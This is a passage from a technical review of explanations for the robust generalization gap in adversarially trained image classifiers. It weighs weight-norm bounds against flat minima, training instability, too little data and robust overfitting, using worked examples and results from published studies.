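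So the gaps are not proportional to the bounds. Perhaps nobody should have expected them to be, since a gap cannot exceed 100% and the bounds are in the billions. The gap may still tend to be larger when the norm-to-margin ratio is larger. But a single pair of networks is very weak evidence for this, because if two networks differ in both norm and gap, the one with the larger norm will also have the larger gap half the time by chance.

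The other seven pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each pair only one network was adversarially trained, and adversarial training changes much more than the norms. Any of its other effects would correlate with the gap equally well. Xiao and colleagues suggest, for example, that the standard gap may grow because the network overfits to adversarial examples, which could happen with or without larger weights. Comparing adversarially trained networks that have different norms would separate these possibilities better than adding more such pairs.

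There is also little reason to trust the exact ratios. For an adversarially trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the 2023 paper reports a robust gap of 51.41% and the 2026 paper reports 58.90%. The experiments are similar, so the 7.5-point difference suggests that these numbers depend on details of the training.

### From 26.34% to 58.90%

The second increase is larger, 32.6 points versus 15.9, and it occurs within a single network, so the weight norms are the same for both gaps.

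The network misclassifies 2,634 of the 10,000 test images when they are clean and 5,892 under attack, so the attack adds 3,258 errors, almost a third of the test set. On the 50,000 training images, the same attack adds ten errors, or 0.02%. The difference between these two rates is the amount by which the robust generalization gap exceeds the clean one. The norm product limits how far an attack can move the scores, but the limit is the same for training and test images, so it cannot explain why the attack succeeds so much more often on test images.

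Xiao and colleagues point to ε, which enters the bound through C_adv, as an explanation for the larger gap. But ε makes the bound only about 3% larger, which would raise a gap of 26.34% to about 27%. To raise it to 58.90%, ε would have to be about 1.24 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is more than the difference between black and white.

The width factor in C_adv, which comes from the method of proof, makes C_adv more than 5,000 times as large as C_std, so the predicted robust gap would be above 130,000%. One candidate is far too small and the other far too large, and neither explains the factor of 2.24 that the table requires.

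The remaining factor is the margin, which is smaller on attacked training images than on clean ones, as this explanation requires. After the 3% from ε, the clean margin would have to be about 2.2 times the attacked margin to account for the rest. The lowest margins that Xiao and colleagues plot for VGG-19 are about 4.5, so the clean margin of the adversarially trained network would have to be close to 10 or higher. The standard-trained VGG-19 networks reach about 8. A value of 10 is possible, and running the clean training images through the trained network once would be enough to check.

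If the margin were responsible for the second increase, that increase would belong to W, which includes the margin. W_adv would then have one value for clean images and another, more than twice as large, for attacked images. Xiao and colleagues instead assign the increase to C_adv and call it unavoidable, a conclusion that would no longer follow because training can change margins.

Even a perfect match would not explain why the attack changes the network's answer on 3,258 test images. Both margins come from training images, 95% of which keep a margin of about 4.5 or more under attack. Either the 3,258 test images had much smaller margins before the attack, or the scores change much faster around them than around the training images. Measuring the test images' margins before the attack and how fast the scores change around them would show which, and neither measurement involves weight norms.

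## The objection that norms are a poor yardstick

A sceptic can accept that adversarially trained VGG networks have larger norm products and larger generalization gaps, but still doubt that the norms explain the gaps. The norm-based bounds are extremely large, a common type of layer can make the norms arbitrary, and norms have predicted gaps on clean images poorly. Adversarial training also changes more than the norms, so comparing it with standard training can't isolate their effect.

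### Bounds in the billions

Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ for their VGG networks, although the gap can be at most 1. Reducing the 2023 bound for the standard-trained VGG-19 to 1 would take about 9 × 10²² training images instead of 50,000.

The theorem would therefore hold for any pair of gaps, even if the standard-trained network had a gap of 100% and the adversarially trained one, whose bound is 45 times as large, had none. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) make the same point about bounds in general in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Almost all bounds are vacuous for current networks, so their proofs are not evidence that the quantity in the bound causes the gap.

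The reply is that the norm explanation only requires the bound to rank the networks correctly. If the bound overstates every gap by a similar factor, networks with larger bounds will still tend to have larger gaps. There was some support for this on clean images. Yin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that bounds normalized by the margin tend to match experimental results.

But the factor may not be similar for all networks. Much of the excess comes from multiplying the norms, which assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. For example, we can compare two small networks, each with two inputs and two layers.

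- In network A, the first layer multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite. The product of the spectral norms is 9, but each value ends up multiplied by only 0.3.
- In network B, both layers multiply the first value by 2 and the second by 0.1. The product is 4, and B really does multiply the first value by 4.

A has more than twice the norm product of B, yet B can move its scores 13 times as far.

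Small differences of this kind compound over 19 layers. An overestimate by a factor of 3 per layer comes to about 1.2 × 10⁹, roughly the size of the whole bound. In the 2023 measurements, the norm term grew by about 17% per layer under adversarial training. If the overestimate per layer also grew by 17%, the real stretch would be the same with and without adversarial training.

Once the claim is only about order, the theorem no longer proves it, and the claim becomes a hypothesis that needs support from measurements.

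### Rescaling with batch normalization

Dividing the norm product by the margin removes the effect of rescaling only if the scores grow along with the weights. In many image classifiers they don't, because of batch normalization. This step subtracts from each output of a layer its mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses a stored mean and standard deviation instead of computing them for each batch.

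Suppose the first layer has a single output, 3x₁ + 4x₂, so its Frobenius norm is 5. After a ReLU, the second layer multiplies the result by 2 for the "cat" score and by 0 for the "dog" score, so its norm is 2. For a cat image with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first layer outputs 7, and the scores are 14 for "cat" and 0 for "dog".

We now add batch normalization before the ReLU, with a stored mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2, and a learned scale of 1 and shift of 0. The 7 becomes (7 − 3)/2 = 2, and the scores are 4 and 0. If we multiply the first layer's weights by 10, its output becomes 70, but the mean becomes 30 and the standard deviation 20, so the normalized value is still 2.

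| Network | First-layer weights | Norm product | Margin | Norm-to-margin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | (3, 4) | 10 | 14 | 0.71 |
| No normalization, first layer × 10 | (30, 40) | 100 | 140 | 0.71 |
| Batch normalization | (3, 4) | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Batch normalization, first layer × 10 | (30, 40) | 100 | 4 | 25 |

The two networks with batch normalization give the same scores for every input, clean or attacked, so they have the same gaps. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes the match slightly inexact.) Yet one network's ratio is ten times the other's, and a different multiplier would produce any other positive ratio. Switching to the spectral or the (1,∞) norm doesn't help, because both norms grow by the same factor.

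Training can change a layer's scale even if nobody rescales it deliberately. If stretching a layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along the weight vector, so a plain gradient step is perpendicular to that vector and always makes it longer. For example, weights of length 5 that take a step of length 1 end up with length √26, or about 5.1. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the norm settles where the two effects balance.

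Adversarially trained networks could have larger norms for a reason unrelated to how they classify images. The loss under attack is harder to reduce, so its gradients may well stay larger, and larger gradient steps shift the balance with weight decay towards a larger norm. Using the same optimizer and weight decay for both standard and adversarial training doesn't rule this out.

There is a simple remedy. After training, the stored mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers, so the layer and its normalization together amount to a single layer:

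$$\frac{3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3}{2} = 1.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5 .$$

With the normalization folded in, the layer has weights (1.5, 2) and a norm of 2.5. The rescaled network gives (30x₁ + 40x₂ − 30)/20, which is the same layer, so both networks have a norm product of 5 and a ratio of 1.25. Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalization into the weights of all their networks before computing any measure.

The problem could affect the VGG measurements, because VGG networks come with and without batch normalization. These networks probably had it, since a starting step size of 0.1 is hard to use in a plain 19-layer stack without it, and Jiang and colleagues found it crucial for getting all of their own networks to a low training loss. Neither point proves it. If the VGGs did use batch normalization, the larger norm product in all eight pairs is convincing only if the measured norms include the normalization.

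The norm product also depends on which parameters it counts. A normalization layer with 512 learned scales, all equal to 1, stretches nothing, but the Frobenius norm of those scales is √512, so counting them as another layer would multiply the product by about 22.6. Xiao and colleagues link to their code from the paper's page at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, so others can check both points. Anyone who retrains the eight pairs can also fold in the normalization and recompute the products.

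### The record of norms on clean images

The largest test of norms as predictors of the gap is seven years old and covers only standard training on clean images. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed about 40 measures for them. The main set has 2,187 (3⁷) networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width). They trained each network until its loss reached about 0.01, so differences in training error could explain little of the variation in the gap.

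They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order, while random guessing gives 0. They also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged these values over all seven settings to get Ψ.

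The two measures closest to the norm-to-margin ratio did poorly.

| Setting that varies | Product of Frobenius norms over margin | Product of spectral norms over margin |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.513 | −0.308 |
| Dropout | −0.291 | −0.782 |
| Learning rate | 0.579 | −0.702 |
| Depth | −0.907 | −0.907 |
| Optimizer | 0.364 | −0.166 |
| Weight decay | 0.739 | −0.148 |
| Width | −0.088 | −0.179 |
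| Average over settings (Ψ) | 0.130 | −0.456 |
| All pairs of networks (τ) | −0.295 | −0.570 |

A τ of −0.295 means that the Frobenius version puts only about 35% of pairs in the right order, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. The spectral version gets about 21% right. Even the small differences in training loss that remained after training had a Ψ of 0.147, slightly better than the Frobenius version's 0.130. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

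The Frobenius version does poorly mainly because of depth. These networks have 7, 13 or 25 layers with weights. With an average norm of 5 per layer, the product is about 78,000 for 7 layers and 3 × 10¹⁷ for 25, so deeper networks nearly always have larger products, but they tend to have smaller gaps. A network's parameter count gives almost the same coefficient for depth, −0.909.

Another of their measures, which they call the sum of Frobenius norms, confirms this. For the six settings other than depth, its coefficients are identical to those of the plain product without the margin. For depth, its coefficient is +0.913, while the product's is −0.909. The two measures evidently rank networks of equal depth alike and differ only in how they compare networks of different depths. That difference raises τ over all pairs from −0.297 for the product to 0.418 for the sum.

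This partly defends the norm explanation, because each comparison of W_adv with W_std involves two networks of the same depth. If we leave out depth, the Frobenius version's coefficients average 0.30, so about 65% of pairs are in the right order. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of about two percentage points, and that ranking's coefficients average 0.46.

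The defence fails for the spectral norm. Its coefficients are negative for every setting, and they still average −0.38 when depth is excluded. Jiang and colleagues also tested a full spectral bound as well as the product, and its Ψ was −0.434. This is a problem for the 2023 paper, which names spectral complexity as the likely reason for the larger robust gap.

More dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step, usually makes the gap smaller. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained with more dropout tended to have larger norms, and suggested that dropout was partly responsible. So a training method that makes fitting harder can raise both norms and still shrink the gap. Adversarial training also makes fitting harder, so its larger norms need not be what widens its gap.

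An average such as Ψ can also hide complete failures. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), who also studied standard training, showed that how reliable a measure looks can depend strongly on the experimental conditions. A measure that orders every pair correctly in eight comparisons out of ten and every pair wrongly in the other two has an average error of only 20%, but it is useless to anyone who needs one of those two comparisons. For the robust gap, the comparison that matters is between standard and adversarial training, which Jiang and colleagues did not include among their seven settings.

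Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested how well results on clean images carry over to altered ones, using three kinds of convolutional network. They computed each measure on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and the gap on altered test images, some with corruptions and some with sequences of small perturbations. To find failures that an average would hide, they compared pairs of configurations that differ in one setting and recorded how often the measure and the gap ranked the two networks in opposite orders.

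They conclude that the usefulness of the measures is "strongly regime-dependent", and that a measure that works well on clean images may not work well on altered ones. Some of the best single measures were based on how fast the loss changes with the input, and others on how fast it changes with the weights. They do not single out norms or margins as promising families.

Nobody computed the changes to these images against the network under test, so the images aren't adversarial examples and the study doesn't show that norms fail under attack. It does weaken arguments from clean images, so neither the poor results of Jiang and colleagues nor the good results that Yin and colleagues mentioned can settle whether norms are linked to the robust gap. The same caution applies to the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, which found that norms can grow with the training set while the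 gap shrinks.

### One contrast, repeated eight times

The eight pairs of VGG networks all repeat the same comparison, so anything else that differs between standard and adversarial training tracks the robust gap as well as the norm product does. For example, adversarial training with 20 steps of PGD takes 21 gradient computations per weight update instead of one. The adversarially trained network used more computation in every pair, just as it had the larger norm product, but this doesn't show that the extra computation causes the gap.

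A measure can also correlate well with the gap across a mixed set of networks just by separating the two kinds of training. The eight pairs contain 16 networks, which allow 120 pairwise comparisons, 64 of them between a standard-trained and an adversarially trained network. Suppose every adversarially trained network has a larger gap than every standard-trained one. A measure that ranks every adversarially trained network above every standard-trained one, but orders networks of the same kind at random, would then get an average τ of 64/120, or 0.53. The best of Jiang and colleagues' measures reached 0.484 on their CIFAR-10 networks.

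The overall correlation can even have the opposite sign from the one within each kind of training, as with these invented numbers.

| Training | Norm product | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10^12.0 | 10% |
| Standard | 10^12.2 | 9% |
| Standard | 10^12.4 | 8% |
| Adversarial | 10^13.0 | 60% |
| Adversarial | 10^13.2 | 58% |
| Adversarial | 10^13.4 | 56% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between the exponent and the gap is 0.93. Within each kind of training, though, the network with the larger norm product always has the smaller gap. If these were real networks, shrinking the weights of an adversarially trained one would be unlikely to narrow its gap.

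Jiang and colleagues warn about sets of networks like this. In one of their examples, some networks are trained on random labels, which changes the data artificially, so the conclusions may not carry over to ordinary cases. Bartlett and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that margins divided by a complexity measure separate networks trained on random labels from those trained on true ones. Adversarial training also changes the training data, since the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones.

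Defenders of the norm explanation can fairly answer that norms aren't an arbitrary choice, as electricity would be, because they came from the theory before anyone compared the VGG networks. The comparison could also have refuted the explanation, if norm products had been smaller after adversarial training. Passing that test is a good reason to run a harder one, but not a substitute for running it.

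The harder test compares adversarially trained networks with each other, so differences in the kind of training can't create the correlation. Kim and colleagues have since studied a large set of such networks. The norm explanation predicts that, among networks trained against the same attack, those with a larger norm-to-margin ratio should have a larger robust gap, which could easily turn out to be false.

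In such a test, the networks should reach about the same loss on attacked training images, since otherwise differences in fit may account for the differences in the gap. The norms should include any batch normalization, and the margins should all come from training images under the same attack.

Whatever makes the networks' norms differ may also affect the gap directly. More weight decay, for example, might reduce both the norms and the gap even if the norms have no effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues point out that changing only one or two settings can't show whether the norms themselves affect the gap. A better test changes the norms in several unrelated ways, such as through weight decay, the length of training and the perturbation radius. If the gap follows the norm-to-margin ratio each time, a separate explanation for every setting becomes hard to believe. If it follows the ratio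 only when weight decay changes, weight decay is probably affecting the gap in some other way.

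## The rival explanations: flat minima, unstable training and too little data

Researchers have proposed at least three other causes of the robust generalization gap. Training may end at weights where a small change raises the loss sharply, the trained network may depend too much on individual images, or there may be too few training images. If one of these is right, larger norms could be a side effect of adversarial training, or could matter only because they make that cause worse.

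### Flat minima

The attacked loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the average loss on attacked images. Training moves downhill to a low point, or minimum, of the landscape for the training images. The landscape for test images has a similar shape, but its minima lie in slightly different places. This mismatch hardly raises the test loss if the ground around the training minimum is flat, but raises it a lot if the ground is steep.

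Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested this idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They add random noise ν to the weights w, attack the images again with the noisy network as the target, and record how much the attacked loss rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y), \qquad \|\nu_l\|_2\le\xi\,\|w_l\|_2 \text{ in every layer } l.$$

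With ξ = 0.5, the noise in a layer can be up to half as long as the layer's weight vector. If the noise raises the loss only slightly, the minimum is flat.

The limit on the noise is set relative to the size of the weights because flatness, like the norm, can change when the weights are rescaled even if robustness does not. Stutz and colleagues doubled and halved a trained network's weights and measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This common measure of sharpness fell from 1,990 to 505 when the weights were doubled and rose to 7,936 when they were halved, but all three networks had an error of 62.8% under attack. Noise in proportion to the weights grows and shrinks with them, so the rise in loss stays the same.

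Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the rise in loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the attacked test loss. The link was weaker, at 0.54, when they chose the noise to do as much damage as possible instead of drawing it at random. Five of their 19 training variants show how the rise in loss relates to the gap in error:

| Training variant | Attacked training error | Attacked test error | Robust gap | Average rise in loss | Attacked test error with early stopping |
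|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 52.1 points | 1.21 | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 53.2 points | 0.65 | 54.0% |
| Cyclic step size | 35.4% | 53.6% | 18.2 points | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 43.1% | 54.3% | 11.2 points | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 5.7 points | 0.32 | 48.9% |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, and a cyclic step size rises and falls during training. Early stopping uses the network saved at its best epoch instead of its last. This helps because of robust overfitting, in which test error under attack rises late in adversarial training while training error under attack keeps falling. Stutz and colleagues found that the minimum also becomes sharper during robust overfitting.

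The flat networks have much smaller gaps, but they also fit the training images much less well. The nine flattest variants all misclassify at least 30% of attacked training images, while the other ten misclassify at most 20.8%. Flatness may therefore partly measure how far training has progressed. Label smoothing makes the network flatter, almost halving the rise in loss, while keeping the training error low. Its gap is still no smaller than that of plain adversarial training, which counts against flatness as an explanation of the gap in error. Stutz and colleagues mostly compare losses, because label smoothing can make wrong answers less confident without correcting them.

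Later results are mixed as well. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) cites two 2024 studies in which flatness correlates poorly with robust generalization. In a large comparison, Kim and colleagues found no single measure that predicts robust generalization perfectly.

### Training for flatness

Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to produce flat minima directly with adversarial weight perturbation. As Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *S2O*, the method adds a second maximization to adversarial training. PGD first finds a change to the images that raises the loss, then the method finds a small change to the weights that raises it further. Training lowers the loss at these altered weights. The change to each layer's weights is limited to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm, so making the weights larger doesn't avoid the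 penalty.

In the table, this method reduces the gap by 40.9 points, but only 8.5 come from a lower test error and 32.4 come from a higher training error. Its test error is 0.3 points lower than that of plain adversarial training with early stopping, a difference well within chance on the 1,000 test images that Stutz and colleagues used. Xu and Zhang also observed a high training loss with this method and suggest that its penalty is too strong.

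Another approach penalizes the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, which measures the total curvature of the loss. In *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) report that this penalty was consistently among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also clearly improved accuracy on attacked test images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Neither method is designed to reduce the norms, so their success suggests that changing the norms is not the only way to influence robust generalization.

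### An index that joins norms to flatness

Xu and Zhang combine weight norms and curvature in a single number, the Weight-Curvature Index:

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \|W_k\|_F\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)},$$

where $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer k and $\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)$ is the trace of the Hessian for that layer's weights.

The index comes from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which adds noise to the weights. If the noise in layer k has variance $\sigma_k^2$, the layer contributes two terms to the bound:

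$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\operatorname{Tr}(H_k),$$

where λ is a constant. More noise lowers the norm term, because the weights then need less precision, but it raises the curvature term, because the noise increases the loss. The best choice of $\sigma_k^2$ makes the sum $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times the layer's part of the index. Xu and Zhang leave out one other term of the bound on the assumption that it is small.

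Suppose a layer has a norm of 6 and a trace of 4. It adds the norm times the square root of the trace to the index, which is 6 × 2 = 12. If we double the layer's weights and batch normalization cancels the change, the norm becomes 12 and the trace falls to 1, since second derivatives shrink by a factor of four. The layer then adds 12 × 1 = 12, the same as before.

This makes the index close to a measure of relative flatness. Near a minimum, noise of length $\xi\|W_k\|_F$ in random directions raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\xi^2\|W_k\|_F^2\operatorname{Tr}(H_k)/N_k$, where $N_k$ is the number of weights in the layer. Relative flatness contains the same product of norm and curvature. The norm mainly corrects the curvature for scale, so a link between the index and the gap would support the flatness explanation more than the norm explanation. The index also sums over layers, so a small increase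 in every layer does not compound as it does in the norm product.

Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and plotted the index beside the gap over 200 epochs. The curves follow similar trends, but any two quantities that rise during training will have similar curves, even if neither affects the other. The norms mattered most early in training, and the trace mattered most after epoch 100, when the step size dropped.

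They also used the index to adjust the step size during training. The final network reached 52.98% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.35% for a fixed schedule. The result hardly depended on whether the adjustment started at an index of 10 or 100, so the different step sizes may have helped more than the index. The trace also has a weakness, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in it, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out. For example, eigenvalues of 5 and −4 give a trace of 1, although the loss curves strongly in both directions.

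In a later version of the paper, retitled *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang study the curvature directly. They explain robust overfitting through the step size η. Training with momentum κ, which carries over part of each previous update, is stable only where the Hessian's eigenvalues stay below 2(1 + κ)/η. With κ = 0.9, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 38 to 380. Training can then enter sharper regions and further reduce the loss on attacked training examples. The largest eigenvalues grew fourfold between epochs 100 and 150.

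The new bound still contains a term for the squared length of all the weights. After the step size drops, this term is much smaller than another part of the bound, and Xu and Zhang consider its effect on robust overfitting negligible. This counts against total weight size as a cause, but not against the norm-to-margin ratio, which the bound does not contain.

### Unstable training

The stability explanation concerns how much one training image can change the trained network. Suppose we train two networks on sets of images that differ in a single image. If their expected losses on any image differ by at most s, the expected gap between training and test loss is also at most s. When s is small, whether an image was in the training set makes little difference to its expected loss.

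With an ordinary smooth loss, two such runs separate slowly because they receive different images only when the differing image comes up, about once every n steps for n training images. Under attack, the loss has kinks that can separate the runs at any step. For a classifier with one weight w, an input x and a loss of −wx, an attacker who can move x by ε raises the loss by ε|w|. The slope of the attacked loss is −x + ε when w is positive and −x − ε when w is negative. Two runs with weights of 0.001 and −0.001 therefore have slopes that differ by 2ε, even on the same image.

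Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, turn this into a bound. If the loss is convex in the weights, so that it has no separate valleys, then after T steps with step sizes $\alpha_t$

$$\text{expected robust gap}\;\le\;\Big(2LL_z(\varepsilon+\Delta)+\frac{2L^2}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the input. Δ is the amount by which the attack used in training falls short of the strongest one. Without an attack, only the 1/n term remains. At ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the ε term is about 1,570 times as large as the 1/n term if L equals $L_z$ and Δ is zero. According to Xiao and colleagues, attacked test accuracy in long training runs falls at a rate between $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ and $\varepsilon T$.

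The bound gives a reason for the robust gap to exceed the standard gap, but it fits the timing of robust overfitting poorly. Stutz and colleagues trained for 150 epochs and cut the step size tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. The attacked test error began to rise shortly after epoch 60. By then the sum of the step sizes had already reached 95% of its final value, so stopping at epoch 60 lowers the bound by only 5%, whereas early stopping in the experiment reduced the test error from 62.8% to 54.6%. The poor fit doesn't refute the stability explanation, because the bound assumes convexity, which deep networks lack, and an upper limit need not follow the actual gap.

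*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that uniform stability also does not depend on the data distribution. The same $L$, $L_z$ and step sizes give the same bound whether the labels are correct or random.

Norms do not appear in the formula, but they can affect L and $L_z$ because later layers can amplify the effect of a change in an earlier layer's weights. Larger norms could therefore make training less stable, but only if they make the loss or its gradient change faster.

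### Too little data

Perhaps 50,000 images are enough to learn to classify clean images but not attacked ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues study this with a simple model that has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each image is y times a fixed pattern θ, plus random noise of the same strength in every pixel. They choose the noise so that a single training image is enough to learn to classify clean images well.

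In one example, each image has 10,000 pixel values, θ is +1 or −1 in each position, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weight vector is the average of its training images, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right when the score multiplied by the label is positive. The attacker may change every pixel value by 0.5. Typical results follow.

| | 1 training image | 25 training images |
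|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 40,700 | 11,700 |
| Label × score, new clean image | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Label × score, new attacked image | −10,300 | 4,200 |
| Label × score, attacked training image | 239,700 | 14,200 |

With one training image, the clean score of a new image varies by about 2,600 around 10,000, so it is almost never negative. But the weights contain the noise of that one image, and the attacker can use every noisy weight to lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,300. Almost every new image is then misclassified, while the training image remains correct by a wide margin. The standard gap is therefore close to zero, but the robust gap is close to 100 points. Averaging 25 images removes most of the noise and leaves both gaps close to zero.

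The number of images needed for robust classification grows with the number of pixel values d. One image is enough for clean classification as long as the standard deviation of the noise grows no faster than the fourth root of d. At that limit, the variance grows like √d. Averaging n images divides the variance by n, so n must also grow like √d to offset the added noise. With 16 times as many pixel values, the classifier needs about four times as many images. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) restates the result of Schmidt and colleagues as a lower limit of a constant times √d images for robust learning in this model.

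In this example, the norm-to-margin ratio doesn't track the robust generalization gap. The classifier trained on one image has a gap of 100 points, and the one trained on 25 images has a gap of zero. But the sum of absolute weights divided by the attacked training margin is 0.17 for the first and 0.82 for the second. The first classifier's margin is large because it has memorized the noise in its only training image. Dividing by √n, as the bounds do, gives about 0.17 and 0.16, so the ratio still doesn't distinguish the two gaps.

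Real photographs are not fixed patterns with independent noise, so the √d rate is a poor guide to how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Experiments with extra images support the general point about data more directly. Stutz and colleagues reduced the test error under attack to 48.9% by adding unlabelled images, while none of their other 18 variants got below 53.0%, even with early stopping. The gap between training and test error also shrank, though much of that again came from a higher training error. More recent methods, cited by Jin and colleagues, train on additional images generated by diffusion models.

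The evidence is mixed on whether extra data helps by making the minimum flatter. Stutz and colleagues measured a rise in loss of only 0.32 with the extra images, the second smallest of their 19 variants. But in the later version of their paper, Xu and Zhang found that training with unlabelled images improved test results without reducing the Hessian's eigenvalues as consistently as adversarial weight perturbation did. The two measurements are hard to compare because the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights.

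### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose two networks train on the same images against the same attack and reach the same attacked training error in equally flat minima, but one ends with ten times the norm-to-margin ratio. That network should have the larger gap if norms drive the gap, but the gaps should be equal if flatness does. Such a pair is possible because the norm product is only an upper limit, so norms can grow without making the minimum sharper. Varying weight decay isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because stronger weight decay also made the minima flatter in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues.

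The instability explanation can be tested by holding the norms fixed and varying the training. If it is right, two networks with the same final norms should have different gaps when one took more or larger steps through regions where the attacked loss has kinks. Changing the norms should also not affect the gap if the loss and its gradient change no faster than before.

Adding images does little to distinguish the norm explanation from the data explanation, because the norm bounds shrink as 1/√n and both explanations therefore predict a smaller gap. The part of the stability bound that contains ε doesn't shrink with n, which fits badly with the benefit of extra images. A better test of the norm and data explanations is to shrink the norms while keeping the training set the same. If too little data is the limit, the test error under attack should stay near the level that early stopping already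 reaches, about 53% to 55% for most of the ResNet-18 variants above, and any further narrowing of the gap should come from a higher training error. If the norms are the cause, the test error should fall while the training error stays low.

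## Whether norms rise when the gap opens during training

Most of the comparisons so far use networks at the end of training. But the robust gap also widens during a single training run, so the norm explanation can also be tested within a run. If norms drive the gap, the norm-to-margin ratio should rise when the gap opens.

### Robust overfitting step by step

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked training and test errors throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with unusually wide layers, against 10-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

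1. For the first 100 epochs, training looked normal.
2. Shortly after the first drop in step size, attacked test error briefly fell to 43.2%, its lowest point in the run.
3. It then rose and ended at 51.4%, while attacked training error kept falling. The gap therefore widened from both sides.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets. In the table, "best" is the lowest attacked test error of any checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), and "final" is the average attacked test error over the last five epochs.

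| Dataset | Attack | Best attacked test error | Final attacked test error | Clean test error, best checkpoint | Clean test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
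| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

The ImageNet rows are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train networks that others had published, and the final error under ℓ∞ attacks had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. They also give three different values for the ℓ2 radius (76/255, 128/255 and 3).

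Picking the checkpoint with the lowest of many noisy test errors slightly understates its error, but this hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where the final error had a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the rise was 8.2 points. In a separate run with a smaller network, Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from training. That checkpoint's test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the one chosen on the test set itself.

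Smoother step-size schedules didn't prevent robust overfitting either. They only removed the sharp dip after the drop, so their best checkpoints were worse.

Later methods can largely prevent the late rise in test error. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares three ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measuring test error under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD. With plain adversarial training, test error rose from 52.0% at the best checkpoint to 57.5% at the end. Averaging the weights over many points in training reduced the rise to 0.3 points (51.1% to 51.4%), and the paper's own method removed it (51.1% to 51.0%).

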